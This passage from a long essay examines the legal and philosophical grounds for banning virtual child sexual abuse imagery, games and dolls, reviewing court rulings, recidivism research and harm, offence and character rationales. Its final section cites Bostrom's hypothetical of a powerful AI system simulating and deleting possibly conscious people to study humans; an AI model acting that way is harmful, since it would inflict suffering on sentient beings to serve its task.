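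The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the seven, held that games are speech, like books and films. He thought *Stevens* settled most of the case, because America has no tradition of keeping depictions of violence from children. His evidence included "Hansel and Gretel", in which the children kill their captor by baking her in an oven. The state argued that games are different because players carry out the violence themselves. Scalia thought this was a difference of degree, since good literature also draws readers into what the characters do.

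In a separate opinion, Alito pointed out that *Stevens* had left room for a narrower ban on films of cruelty. Scalia replied in a footnote that *Stevens* had left room only for bans on films of real crimes, and that nobody claimed the virtual characters in the games were "criminally liable". A film of a dogfight, unlike a killing in a game, is evidence that somebody broke the law.

Because the law restricted protected speech, California had to show that the law was necessary to solve an actual problem. The state relied mainly on studies by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few others. Scalia noted that every court to consider this research had rejected it as proof. Most of it showed only correlation, and the measured effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had admitted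 in a similar case that violent games had about the same effect as violent television, and that researchers had found the same effects after children watched Bugs Bunny or looked at a picture of a gun.

The last admission hurt California's case more than the weakness of the studies did. If the effects were real, the state had no reason to restrict games but not cartoons. The law also did not treat games as truly dangerous, since an aunt or uncle could legally give a child any of them. Scalia concluded that the state might have disliked the games' content more than it feared their effects.

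He wrote that violent games may be a problem, and that perhaps none of the Justices would let their own children play them. But the state bore "the risk of uncertainty", and it lost because its evidence was ambiguous. Canadian and German judges, faced with conflicting studies of sexual drawings and dolls, let the legislature act on a reasonable fear. Justice Stephen Breyer took a similar approach in *Brown*. He admitted that he could not tell which psychologists were right, but would have upheld the law anyway.

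Alito, who voted against the law only because it was too vague, had described games in which players dismember their victims or kill members of a particular race. Scalia replied that "disgust is not a valid basis for restricting expression", and that Alito's examples showed how easily a law about harm becomes a law about hateful ideas. Scalia thus rejected the offence rationale outright, but only for speech that isn't obscene. In the same opinion, he accepted that a state may keep sexual material from minors without proving harm to the standard he demanded of California.

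Breyer had complained at the hearing that a state may stop a shop from selling a thirteen-year-old a picture of a naked woman, but not a game in which the child tortures people for an hour. The industry's lawyer, Paul Smith, answered that Americans have always made violent stories for children but never sexually explicit ones. This is true, and history decides the matter under the Court's approach, but it does not explain why simulated violence should be more acceptable than simulated sex.

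### The gamer's dilemma

In a 2009 article, *The Gamer's Dilemma*, the philosopher Morgan Luck challenged readers to find a morally relevant difference between committing murder and molesting a child in a video game. Most people see nothing wrong with the first and, if asked why, say that nobody really dies. But nobody is really abused when a player molests a fictional child, and almost everyone thinks that playing such a game would be wrong. Anyone who can't find a difference has to accept both acts, including one that most people find vile, or condemn both, along with a large part of popular entertainment.

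The simplest reply is that the consequences differ. Perhaps players who abuse virtual children become more likely to abuse real ones, whereas players who shoot virtual soldiers don't go on to shoot anybody. That would be a good answer if it were true. But most people who condemn virtual child abuse do so without waiting for studies, and they would hardly change their minds if a particular player turned out to be no danger to anyone. The standard of proof also has to be consistent. Someone who agrees with Scalia that small and disputed effects cannot justify restricting violent games has to produce better evidence about games that simulate child abuse, or explain why weaker evidence is enough.

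Luck considers the suggestion that players kill to win, as a chess player takes a pawn, rather than because they enjoy killing. He answers that most people would still object to a game in which abusing a child was one way to reach the treasure, even if the player cared only about the treasure. Besides, many players clearly enjoy the killing.

Christopher Bartel argued in 2012 that the difference is that a game showing the sexual abuse of a child is child pornography, while a game showing a murder usually isn't pornography at all. He borrowed the philosopher Neil Levy's idea that such images are wrong even when no real child appears in them, because they make inequality sexually attractive and so contribute to the unequal position of women. Luck and Nathan Ellerby replied that a game need not show the act. The screen could go dark while the story made clear what the player's character was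 doing, and the player's choice would seem nearly as bad. Another weakness is that Levy's argument explains a wrong against children by its effects on women, which few people who object to the game have in mind.

Stephanie Patridge answers that some images have a social meaning that players cannot cancel by saying it is only a game. A game with racist caricatures meant to be funny refers to a real history of oppression, and a player who doesn't care about that shows a lack of sympathy for the people who suffered it. Sexual images of children may also have such a meaning. This account is persuasive about racism, and it fits the case Alito raised. It is less obvious why murder should have no such meaning, since many players live in countries with a recent history of war.

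In 2015, Rami Ali tried to resolve the puzzle by looking at the type of game. A serious story might include murder or child abuse, and a player who carries out either act may be doing no more than a reader or an actor does. But Ali held that both are wrong in a game that simply offers them as something to enjoy. He is right that context matters, and people often make an unfair comparison between a cheerful shooting game and a simulator built for paedophiles. But even in two otherwise identical games, where the player wanders through a town doing whatever he likes, most people will forgive the murders and not the abuse.

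Other answers concern the player. Jens Kjeldgaard-Christiansen suggested in 2020 that people assume different motives in the two cases. Somebody might kill in a game for the challenge, the story or the spectacle, but it is hard to think of a reason to abuse a virtual child for fun except arousal. This seems to describe what most people are thinking, and section 62 is similar because it covers only images that must be assumed to exist for arousal. But the act in the game then matters mainly as evidence of the player's desires. The explanation gives no reason to object to a player who lacks the desire. It also has the same difficulty as Danaher's argument about robots, because the state would be punishing someone for what he wants.

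In 2022 Luck offered his own solution, which is that some wrongs, including child abuse, are so grave that people should not treat them lightly, even in fiction. Murder is grave too, but he thinks the gravity of child abuse makes it worse to treat as a game. This idea explains why a sober film about abuse is acceptable when a game about it is not. It does not easily explain why players think no worse of themselves for wiping out whole cities for points in conquest games, although mass killing is as grave as any wrong.

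Simon Coghlan and Damian Cox (2023) focus instead on what playing feels like. They think the important emotion is self-repugnance, the disgust a player feels at himself for taking part in a repugnant act in imagination. Killing in a game seldom produces it. Their account is true to experience, but a player who felt no disgust would seem to escape criticism, though he is surely the most troubling player of all. They could say that he ought to feel it, but they would then have to explain why, and the explanation would be the difference Luck asked for.

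Part of the trouble may be that murder is the wrong comparison. Victims in games usually die at once, often without a face or a name, so the player never has to imagine what they go through. Child abuse can't be imagined without the victim's suffering, because that suffering is central to what makes it wrong. Torture is the closer parallel, and many people who happily shoot virtual enemies are uneasy about torturing one. *Grand Theft Auto V* drew strong complaints in 2013 over a scene in which the player has to torture a prisoner. California's legislators had drawn roughly the same line when they required a conscious victim.

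This narrows the dilemma without removing it. The torture scene caused an argument but the game stayed on sale, while a game built around the sexual abuse of a child would be illegal to own in Britain. Suffering alone does not explain so large a difference, and the rest probably has to do with sex and childhood. None of this explains why a law should follow the feeling. The suffering in both games is fictional, whereas the dogs in Stevens's films really were hurt, and he was still free to sell the films.

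## Evidence on whether the images lead to abuse

Courts disagree about how much doubt should stop a legislature from acting, and the amount of doubt about sexual images of children depends on the danger in question. The simplest claim is that looking at the images makes some people more likely to abuse a child. Defenders of the bans also say that abusers use the images for grooming, that virtual images sustain demand for real ones, and that realistic fakes take up time police could have spent finding real children. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one of them might justify a ban even if the others were false. Almost all the research concerns images of real children.

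### What convicted viewers had already done

To find out whether viewing the images leads to abuse, researchers study people the police have caught, and either look for abuse in their past or follow them for some years after conviction. An experiment would give the best evidence, but no ethics committee would let researchers show the images to a random half of a group of men and count how many in each half later abused a child, and in most countries doing so would be a crime.

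*Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) combined the results of earlier studies. Twenty-one samples, covering 4,464 online offenders, most of them image offenders, had official records of past offences. About one in eight of these men had a record of a contact offence, meaning a sexual offence involving physical contact with a victim. In studies that relied on self-reports, about half of the offenders admitted to one.

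Part of that gap must come from abuse that nobody reported. Another part may come from the clinical settings of the self-reports, because men in treatment may have worse histories than other offenders or may feel that their therapists expect a confession. Individual studies differ even more widely, as a list in *Child Pornography Offender Behavior* shows. This is a chapter of a 2012 report by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines.

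| Image offenders studied | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 231 in Switzerland | Earlier convictions for contact offences | 1% |
| 318 in New Zealand | Criminal history of a sexual offence against a child under 16 | About 10% |
| American possession cases in a police survey | Abuse found in the same investigation, or an earlier arrest for it | 21% |
| 155 in an American prison treatment programme | Contact offences, including those disclosed in treatment | 85% |

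The figures in this table could support almost any view. In a footnote in *Anderegg*, Judge Lee cited a different figure, from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021). Of the people sentenced in federal court for possession in the 2019 fiscal year, 43.9 per cent had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or alongside the offence.

The Commission's category, which covers nearly half of the offenders, is much wider than contact abuse. It includes earlier convictions for images, online approaches to children, and sexual conversations with police officers posing as children. The Commission also counted allegations that never led to a conviction. Of the 1,340 image offenders in the study, 29.3 per cent had a known or alleged contact offence against a minor, including attempts, and 11.1 per cent had a conviction for one. However, the Commission had warned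 in 2012 that court files miss a good deal of abuse.

None of these figures shows that the images came first. A man who abused a child and began collecting images ten years later is counted the same way as one who collected images first and then abused a child. In the same footnote, reprinted by LAW.co, Lee quoted a 2009 study that could not determine whether sexual fantasies encourage people to act, replay what they have already done, or share a cause with the behaviour.

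The obvious shared cause of viewing images and abusing children is a sexual interest in children. According to the SMART Office's *Internet Facilitated Sexual Offending*, a US Justice Department research review, image offending is linked to paedophilia so strongly that it counts as evidence for the diagnosis. A man with that interest may look at images and also abuse a child without either causing the other. Opportunity matters too. *Online Child Pornography Offenders are Different* (Babchishin, Hanson and VanZuylen, 2014) found that men who had abused children were more likely than image offenders to have access to children.

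### What they do after conviction

Studies that follow convicted viewers over time can at least establish the order of events. The 2011 review found nine such studies, covering 2,630 offenders followed for one and a half to six years. Where the type of new offence was known, 2.0 per cent had committed a contact offence and 3.4 per cent another image offence.

Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of recidivism rates among individuals who commit child sexual exploitation*, combined data on 25,978 people from 30 samples. Official records showed that 1.5 per cent of them committed new contact offences over an average of about five years. The rate was 0.6 per cent among men whose only sexual offences involved images and 8.8 per cent among men who had also committed a contact offence. Baskurt and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the gateway hypothesis,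 which holds that lesser offences lead people to commit more serious ones.

Official records undercount offences, especially online. When researchers asked offenders, 38.3 per cent admitted to new image offences, compared with 4.1 per cent in official records. In one German treatment study, 42 of 49 participants reported new image offences within a year, and police had arrested none of them.

Contact offences may be easier to detect, because the victim can report them. But only two of the studies asked offenders whether they had committed new ones. In one, 3.8 per cent admitted to a contact offence, and in the other, which had only six participants, nobody did. Some old offences are also counted as new because they came to light after the conviction, which overstates reoffending.

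Even a perfect count would not settle whether the images lead to abuse, because these studies have no comparison group. They follow men the police have already caught, and the state has usually punished and supervised them. Some may have stopped looking at images, so the studies cannot show how dangerous they would have been if they had carried on or never started.

If viewing doubled a man's risk of committing a contact offence, from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent over five years, Baskurt and colleagues would have found the same result. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 7,800 viewers and as many similar men who did not view, and it would have to catch every offence. The low rate is therefore strong evidence against the claim that most viewers go on to abuse children, but weak evidence against the claim that viewing makes abuse somewhat more likely, which is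 all that a defender of the bans needs to show.

In 2012 the U.S. Sentencing Commission judged that viewing the images does not cause people to commit other sex offences when no other risk factors are present. The main risk factors were deviant sexual beliefs and an antisocial personality. The Commission added that where such factors exist, the images might strengthen them enough to produce a "tipping-point effect". This is probably the most plausible version of the claim that the images lead to abuse. It implies that any danger is concentrated in a minority of viewers, who would be more dangerous than average even without the images.

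### Substitution and virtual images

There is equally little evidence for the opposite claim, that the images prevent some abuse by giving people an outlet. In the best-known study, the American sexologist Milton Diamond and two Czech colleagues compared police figures from before and after the Czech Republic legalised pornography at the end of communist rule. For years afterwards the country had no law against possessing sexual images of children, and recorded child sexual abuse fell. But much else in Czech life changed at the same time, including the police, so the fall cannot be attributed to the images. The available images also included photographs of real abuse, and the study could not justify legalising those even if Diamond was right.

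The Sentencing Commission, however, reported in 2012 that viewing had not made offenders less likely to abuse children, and that those who thought of their viewing as preventive were less likely to take responsibility for what they had done. This is a reason to distrust their accounts, but an offender who makes excuses may still be right that the images kept him from doing worse. Harper and Lievesley's studies of doll owners also rely on what the owners say about themselves.

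Harper and Lievesley's research is unusual in looking at fictional material. In 2007, Malamuth and Huppin's *Drawing the Line on Virtual Child Pornography* examined whether science could supply the stronger connection between images and abuse that Justice Kennedy had asked for in *Ashcroft*. Malamuth and Huppin knew of no research on the use or effects of virtual images. They assumed that findings about real images would carry over, because the government said it wanted to ban only pictures that viewers could not tell from photographs. They also mentioned a study then under way that used real and virtual pornography of adults to see whether people reacted to both in the same way.

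Their assumption is reasonable for the immediate effect of looking at a picture, but much less so for the follow-up figures, which depend on the type of person as well as the type of picture. Most people in those studies had broken the law by obtaining images of real children. Someone who deliberately keeps to virtual images to avoid involving a child may be less dangerous than they are, and someone who generates images because he has exhausted the real ones may be more dangerous. The newest samples that Baskurt and colleagues combined end in 2021, before the public could use Stable Diffusion, and none of the samples consists of people convicted only over drawings.

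### Grooming

There is better evidence that abusers show sexual images to children. Chief Justice McLachlin called it clear and uncontradicted. Judge Lee described the practice as well known and cited three appeals-court cases in which it had happened. Prosecutors in *Anderegg* allege that a man sent AI-generated images to a minor, which would show, if a jury accepts their account, that these images can be used this way too.

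Nobody seems to have measured how much the images help abusers. The Sentencing Commission found that 93 of its 1,340 offenders, or 6.9 per cent, had sent pornography to minors. But that count combines images of children with adult pornography and offenders' pictures of themselves, and the minors may have included undercover officers. It may also miss men who showed images to a child in person. If adult pornography works just as well for an abuser, he could easily replace virtual images after a ban. Interviews with offenders and victims could show how often the images were of children, and whether the abuser had tried anything else.

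Whether the child in the picture is real matters little for grooming, unlike for viewing, because the child who is shown the picture probably cannot tell. The evidence on grooming therefore applies quite well to realistic virtual images, though it concerns showing images to a child, not merely possessing them.

### Markets and trading groups

Justice White assumed in *Ferber* that people made the images to sell them, but that was no longer typical in the 2010 federal cases that the U.S. Sentencing Commission examined. Most offenders used free file-sharing programs. About a quarter had used commercial websites, but none of the people prosecuted for distribution had run one. By 2019 the median offender had 4,265 images. The Commission knew of no research on whether punishment had affected the market since the internet arrived, and thought such research might be impossible.

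It did find another kind of market, in online groups whose members trade pictures. New pictures bring status, and some groups share little with people who cannot supply any. One offender said that a group's demand for new material made him think of involving his own daughter. Demand in such a group can lead to the abuse of a child even though no money changes hands.

Virtual images might either reduce or increase the abuse linked to this trade. If the groups accept generated pictures as new material, someone could join without hurting anyone. If they insist on records of real abuse, generated pictures will not replace those records and may draw more people into places where members ask for real ones. Police who seize a group's messages could learn how its members treat generated pictures, which would be far more useful than the competing guesses Kennedy and the government made in 2002. Judge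 Lee's worry about training data raises a separate question about what model makers collect.

The groups are also relevant to the Budapest treaty's claim about a subculture that favours abuse. Their members tell one another that children are not harmed, and the Commission thought this could weaken a person's willingness to follow ordinary norms. It found the research inconclusive on whether members are at higher risk of committing other sexual offences. The psychologist Michael Seto told the Commission there was no evidence that offenders who talk to each other are more likely to reoffend. A study of 110 offenders had found that those with a history of contact offences were more likely to have discussed the images with others, but it could not determine whether the discussions or the abuse came first.

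### Police time

The claim about police time does not depend on how the images affect viewers. Testing it would require knowing how many hours investigators spend on children who turn out not to exist, and whether they find fewer real children, or find them later, as a result. The public evidence consists mostly of rising counts of reports, like those of the Internet Watch Foundation, and statements from people who handle them. In his concurrence, Lee quoted the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the United States, as saying that even images of no real child strain the police and hinder the identification of victims. People who handle the reports deserve more trust on this claim than on the psychology of viewers, because they are describing their own work.

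But banning possession would not necessarily save the police much time. Officers who find a realistic picture have to look for the child even if the picture is legal, because they do not yet know whether the child is real. The ban helps them only if it reduces the number of pictures they find. Many of those pictures reach the police because somebody posted or sent them, as Anderegg allegedly did, and a law against distribution already covers that.

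### Legislating under doubt

The evidence probably meets the Canadian standard of "reasoned apprehension of harm", at least for realistic images, but it falls well short of the connection that Kennedy required. A ban on such images may protect some children, but research has not shown that it will.

The case for banning cartoons is even weaker, because they don't waste police time and nobody has shown that the follow-up studies apply to people who own them. Whatever the law on possession, the 43.9 per cent figure is a bad basis for sentencing someone who has only viewed images.

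Researchers can identify dangerous people much better than they can identify dangerous images. Men with a past contact offence have about sixteen times the odds of committing a later one, compared with men who have only image offences. That would justify forbidding convicted abusers to possess even virtual images while they are under supervision, and Malamuth and Huppin argue for treating convicted sex offenders differently from other people. Public Safety Canada's *Internet Sexual Offenders* reports that many online offenders pose a very low risk of contact offences and that intensive treatment services for them may not be the best use of limited resources.

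A legislature that bans virtual material anyway could require police and prosecutors to record whether the images in each case were virtual and whether the owner had ever abused a child. Baskurt and colleagues could not separate virtual images from photographs in their analysis. A later review could do so with these records, though it would need thousands of cases at rates as low as 0.6 per cent.

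## Whether the bans rest on harm, offence or character

Legislators almost always say that a ban protects children, whatever it covers, so their speeches are weak evidence of its basis, and the terms of the law are better evidence. If the British Parliament had banned drawings because abusers show them to children, it would have had no obvious reason to ask whether a drawing was made for arousal, but that question is central to section 62.

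### What each reason predicts

A law against offence would punish people who display the images in public or send them to strangers, but not people who keep them in private. A law meant to help enforce the ban on real photographs would prohibit possession, because people caught with real photographs can claim that they are virtual. But it would cover only images that could pass for photographs, and it would acquit anyone who could show that he had made his without using a real child.

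The harm rationale supports different laws depending on which harm lawmakers fear. If they fear grooming or the spread of bad attitudes, they should start with distribution and leave alone a drawing that only its maker sees. Lawmakers who fear that images feed the viewer's fantasies should target possession, and they have little reason to think a man's own drawing is safer than one he bought.

A law against bad character would ignore all these distinctions. It would cover private drawings, crude cartoons and also stories, since people can enjoy the idea of abuse in words as well as in pictures.

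The table puts four questions to the laws on images, generators and dolls.

| Law | Reaches private possession? | Must the thing look real? | Exempts private creation? | Exempts artistic or classified work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, images of real children | Yes | A real child must appear | No | No |
| US, 1996 Act (struck down) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US, section 1466A | Yes, but not at home in the Seventh Circuit | No | No, on the district judge's view in *Anderegg* | Yes, if it has serious value |
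| Canada, 1993 law after *Sharpe* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New South Wales, as applied in *McEwen* | Yes | No | *McEwen* did not decide | *McEwen* did not decide |
| Sweden, after the manga ruling | Yes | Largely | Yes | No, but possession can be justifiable |
| Britain, pseudo-photographs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Britain, section 62 | Yes | No | No | Classified films only |
| Britain, generators | Yes | No, except in Scotland | No | Does not arise |
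| EU, generators | No | Probably | Yes, for personal use | Does not arise |
| Germany, dolls | Yes | It must resemble a child's body | No | Does not arise |

All the bans except the EU's product ban cover private possession. Offence may explain why lawmakers chose words such as "obscene" and "disgusting", but it can't be the main reason for banning images that people keep to themselves. American law lets people keep films of real animals being tortured, but in most of the country it forbids them to keep obscene drawings of children who never existed. Harm can't easily explain both rules, unless harm to animals counts for very little.

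The private creation column is the best one for telling whether a ban rests on harm or character. A picture that only its maker sees poses the least danger to children, but someone who objects to the maker's character has no reason to think him less guilty. Canada and Sweden exempt private creation, while Britain and Germany do not.

A requirement of realism is weak evidence of the rationale behind a ban. The enforcement rationale would explain one, but the Swedish judges drew their line because people are less likely to identify real children with a crude drawing, and the Budapest treaty's drafters were concerned that images could be used to seduce children. Most of the image bans leave out ordinary written fiction, although Canada's covers texts that encourage abuse and the New South Wales law covers written descriptions more broadly. Leaving out written fiction counts against the character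 rationale, but it counts equally against the theory that images are dangerous because they feed fantasies. A moralist can also reply that literature is valuable enough to outweigh the wrong.

Constitutions complicate the comparison, since a legislature may have kept a law narrow only because judges would have struck down a wider one. Congress turned to obscenity in 2003 after Justice Kennedy's opinion for the Supreme Court had struck down a broader ban. The British Parliament had much more freedom, so its choices are better evidence of its reasons.

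One of those choices, the 2008 law on extreme pornography, concerned adults. Easton (2011) describes this law, which Johnson compared with section 62, in *Criminalising the Possession of Extreme Pornography*. The law covers life-threatening sexual violence and some other extreme acts, but only in images that look real. The Home Office had said in 2005 that it did not mean to cover writing or cartoons. According to the official notes to the Act, viewing the images can desensitise people, and a ban sends "a signal that such behaviour is not considered acceptable". Ministers made much the same claims about drawings of children a year later, but Parliament did not require those images to look real.

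If cartoons can desensitise viewers to the abuse of children, they can presumably desensitise viewers to the rape of adults. Ministers could answer that children deserve protection on weaker evidence, and that may be enough to explain why the law treats the two differently. But most people think a cartoon of child abuse is wrong in a way that a cartoon of violence against adults isn't, and Parliament may have banned it for that reason.

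The penalties in the 2008 law suggest that disgust was not its only basis. The maximum sentence is three years for images of life-threatening violence or serious injury, and two years for images of sex with corpses or animals. Legislators guided mainly by disgust would probably have reversed that order.

### Arguments that refuse the choice

Several writers think that harm, offence and character leave out what is really wrong with virtual material. In *Virtual child pornography* (2002), a response to *Ashcroft*, the philosopher Neil Levy found the evidence that virtual images endanger children inconclusive at best, but he denied that the images are harmless. He argued that sexual images of children necessarily make inequality erotic and so help to keep women subordinate, a claim Bartel later applied to games.

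Levy's argument does not depend on an actual child being involved or on viewers going on to commit crimes, but it also applies to legal pornography. IEET's *The Gamer's Dilemma*, a think tank's summary of the debate about virtual crimes, points out that the same argument is a common objection to mainstream pornography. Most countries let adults own pornography about domination, so Levy has not explained why the law singles out images of children.

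The word "necessarily" is also too strong for the laws as they stand. Section 62 counts anyone under eighteen as a child, so it can cover an obscene drawing of two seventeen-year-olds with no inequality between them. Levy could reply that the law draws its line in the wrong place, but he would then be proposing a different law.

The British law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley made a related argument about adults during the debate on the 2008 law. They argued that pornographic images of rape cause "cultural harm" by helping to sustain a culture in which people take sexual violence less seriously, even if no particular viewer commits a rape because of them. They criticised Parliament for leaving most of these images out of the law. Scotland included them in 2010, as Easton reports, and Parliament added them for England and Wales in 2015.

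Cultural harm does not require an actual child either, since a picture can make abuse seem trivial whether or not the child in it is real. Gray's worry about how a culture sees children and the German majority's second reason for banning dolls are both claims of this kind. Unlike a claim about character, such a claim could turn out to be false, but it would be hard to test because many things shape a culture and any one image adds almost nothing. Similarly, each of the thousands of men who looked at photographs of Amy accounted for only a small part of the harm to her, but she was an identifiable person whose losses a court could count.

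The cultural argument supports a ban on publishing much better than a ban on possession, as Ost noted of a similar claim. Defenders of the possession offence would have to argue that owners create the demand that sustains publishers, which is plausible for someone who downloads images but not for someone who draws his own.

Easton prefers to defend the 2008 law as "benign perfectionism", the view that the state should help people to live well and may use the law to promote good ways of living and discourage bad ones. On her account, the ban respects the dignity of everyone involved, including the viewer, and condemns his activity without condemning him. This defence would not require an actual victim, although Easton accepts that many defenders of free speech would think that criminalising what are effectively comics or fantasies goes too far.

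This argument is close to the character rationale, but it appeals to the viewer's own good rather than his wickedness. A man facing three years in prison is unlikely to notice the distinction between condemning him and condemning only what he did. Easton also says that perfectionists usually accept coercion only after other measures have failed. A government that followed this principle would presumably offer the viewer treatment before prosecuting him.

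Strikwerda (2013), in *When Should Virtual Cybercrime Be Brought under the Scope of the Criminal Law?*, argues that a virtual act should count as a crime only if it has a consequence outside the virtual world that falls under one of the four grounds for punishment that Feinberg discusses: harm to others, offence, harm to oneself and immorality. Killing another player's character in a game normally fails this test. But Dutch judges convicted two minors of theft after they violently forced another *RuneScape* player to give up a virtual amulet and mask, and Strikwerda thinks that taking virtual property can cause a real loss if its owner paid for it with real money.

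Strikwerda then applies the four grounds to virtual child abuse images. She says that making them harms no child, and that there is too little evidence that they seduce children or encourage paedophiles to commit abuse. People trade them in secret, so no unwilling viewer takes offence. People are still disturbed by the bare thought that the images exist. Feinberg treated that reaction as a sign that people already judge the thing immoral, and Strikwerda agrees. She explains the judgement by a norm of equality in sexual relations, which sex between an adult and a child always breaks.

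Strikwerda's norm resembles Levy's, but Levy makes a claim about what the images do to women, while Strikwerda explains why people condemn them. She therefore ends up with moralism, although the title of her earlier chapter, *Virtual child pornography: why images do harm from a moral perspective* (2011), refers to harm. Her account applies even when no actual child is involved, but it doesn't explain why breaking the norm in a picture should be a crime when the law tolerates many pictures that break other moral norms.

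She also classes the dangers that the images will be used to seduce children or will encourage offenders as harm to oneself, though both concern harm to other people. Classing them as harm to others would not change her conclusion, because she thinks the evidence for them is too weak, but the conclusion would then depend on that evidence. Anyone who accepted the Canadian standard of reasoned apprehension of harm could agree with her about the facts and still call the images harmful.

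Strikwerda observes that moral prohibitions vary between countries far more than laws against violence and theft do. The Netherlands permits prostitution, for example, and Morocco permits bigamy. Bans on virtual material vary too. According to Strikwerda, Iceland, Scotland and the United States reserved the right not to apply the Budapest treaty's ban to virtual images. This variation is consistent with the bans expressing local moral judgements, but it could also arise because governments disagreed about weak evidence of harm. *Ashcroft* also probably explains the American reservation.

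The legal scholar Hadeel Al Alosi concludes, much as Strikwerda does, that offence and morality support bans on fictional material better than the harm principle does, and extends this to simple possession. That seems right about morality, but offence supports a possession ban only if people are entitled to protection from merely knowing that an image exists.

### A right to intimate privacy

Matthew Cavedon, in *Carnal Knowledge*, instead bases the whole offence on the real child. He complains that since *Ferber* the U.S. Supreme Court has justified the ban on grounds of harm and economics, treating children as objects of concern and not as people with rights. He proposes that the law recognise a child's right to intimate privacy, a right to keep others from seeing the child's naked body or sexual activity. On this view, looking at the photograph is itself a wrong to the child, even if she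 never learns of it or her face is hidden.

Treating viewing as an invasion of privacy would justify banning possession without any theory about markets. It also explains more clearly what Doyle Paroline did to Amy. The legal scholar Anthony Dillof has argued that each viewer contributes so little to a victim's total injury that the penalties for possession are disproportionate. Cavedon answers that a viewer who invades someone's privacy commits a complete wrong, however many others have done the same, though he admits that this does not settle how much each viewer should pay.

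American practice does not always fit Cavedon's theory. In *United States v. Sherman* (2001), the government had sent a suspect images of real children as part of a sting. Cavedon accepts that nobody who believes every viewing violates the child's rights can consistently do this. Judge Richard Posner, dissenting, argued that the children in the images were not the victims meant by the law, because the real motive for it was society's "sheer disgust" at paedophilia. Cavedon thinks Posner may have read the statute correctly, and finds that disturbing.

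Cavedon's argument probably still rests on harm. Feinberg counted privacy among the interests that the law protects, and a person can lose privacy without knowing it. On his definition of harm, viewing the photograph harms the child because it sets back one of her interests and wrongs her. Cavedon's disagreement is with judges who look for the harm only in the original abuse or in the victim's later distress.

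Unlike the other theories, this one requires an actual child. Cavedon accepts that a wholly generated image therefore violates no identifiable child's right, and neither does a private fantasy about a real one. He leaves virtual material to obscenity law. He thinks that putting a child's face on another body may damage her reputation but doesn't invade her bodily privacy, unless explicit images of an identifiable child were used to make it. American courts are divided over such morphed images. Several federal appeals courts have allowed the state to punish people for them, but in 2008 a New Hampshire court found "no demonstrable harm" in the mere use of a child's face.

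His requirement that the child be identifiable is hard to square with his insistence that a photograph wrongs a child whose face nobody can see. He could say that a photograph has one subject, whereas a generated image may draw on thousands of people, and he does not want every child whose picture helped to train a model to have a claim. His theory would give named victims a right against the user of a generator that reproduces them, but would give nobody a right against the user of a general model if the output showed no one in particular.

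### Which reason explains which law

The laws on photographs of real children rest on harm, whether that harm lies in the abuse itself or in circulating or viewing the images. Posner may be right that disgust gave those laws their popular support, but the harm would justify them without it.

The enforcement rationale best explains the British offence of possessing pseudo-photographs and the American Act of 1996, since both cover images that look real. But both also apply to someone who can prove that he made his image entirely by computer, which enforcement does not require. Lawmakers may have wanted to spare prosecutors an argument about software, or they may have thought that such a person deserved punishment anyway. Congress's finding about society's view of children suggests that at least some lawmakers were concerned with more than proof.

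The Canadian law fits the harm rationale better than any other ban on virtual material. Concerns about proof would not explain why it covers cartoons, nor would concerns about character explain why it exempts private drawings. But the harm rationale cannot easily explain why a crude cartoon that someone bought years ago and never showed to anybody is dangerous enough to justify prison. In New South Wales, Justice Adams gave a reason based on harm for a result that fits the character rationale better, because hardly anyone can have thought that McEwen's parodies of *The Simpsons* put a child at risk.

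Sweden's law rests on mixed grounds. Its drafters wanted to prevent images from violating children in general, an idea somewhere between offence and character, and they also cited grooming. The 2012 ruling kept both reasons but limited the ban for unrealistic drawings. In practice, the law now covers roughly what a ban based on the enforcement rationale would cover, although the judges did not rely on that rationale.

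Section 1466A depends on obscenity, which combines offence with a judgement on the work itself. Since *Anderegg*, offence better explains how the law operates in the Seventh Circuit, where people may keep obscene virtual images at home but may not send them to others. It does not explain the charge of producing such an image in private, which only a judgement on the maker's character or a fear that the maker will share it can explain.

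Section 62 is the clearest case of a character law among the image bans. Gray describes the British approach as one of "indirect harm", and the Act's emphasis on arousal is consistent with a fear of what fantasies might lead to. But the Act covers lone artists and obvious cartoons, and it offers no defence to someone who can prove his image is pure invention. It also exempts classified films, but not a scene that someone has cut out for arousal. An abuser could show a child either version, so the risk of grooming does not explain the distinction. The distinction makes more sense if Parliament cared about why people keep such images.

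Britain's generator offence takes its definitions from existing offences, so its justification depends on theirs. Harm explains the punishment of suppliers and of people who train models on photographs of abuse, but possessing a generator of cartoons is wrong only if section 62 is right to ban possessing the cartoons themselves. The EU ban is based mainly on harm, since it regulates what companies sell and leaves private users to national law, though its recitals also cite human dignity.

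The doll laws are the hardest of these bans to justify by harm alone, because their drafters admitted that they did not know how dolls affect their owners. The German judges still had to find a danger to children, because the constitution would otherwise have protected an owner's private use of a doll. Danaher and Sparrow give reasons to condemn the owner that don't depend on danger, and these are probably closer to what most supporters of the ban believe. Australia's classification of dolls as child abuse material hides the difficulty of showing harm, because it gives an object with no victim the same label as a photograph of a crime.

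## What the bans imply for simulations that might feel

Running a computer simulation might harm a victim, whereas owning a child-like doll does not, whatever the law calls the doll. If a program were sentient, meaning it could have experiences that feel good or bad, anyone who put it through a scene of abuse would be hurting it, and lawmakers could no longer treat it as just an image.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility "mind crime" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a very capable AI system that simulates many people in detail to learn about human behaviour, tests them in various situations and then deletes them, much as researchers kill laboratory rats after an experiment. If the simulated people were conscious, this would be an atrocity even though nothing outside the computer had changed. According to Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety,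 this could happen unintentionally, because the best model of a person may itself be a person. Some writers now use the term more broadly. Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime* applies it to the abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds in general, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics site.

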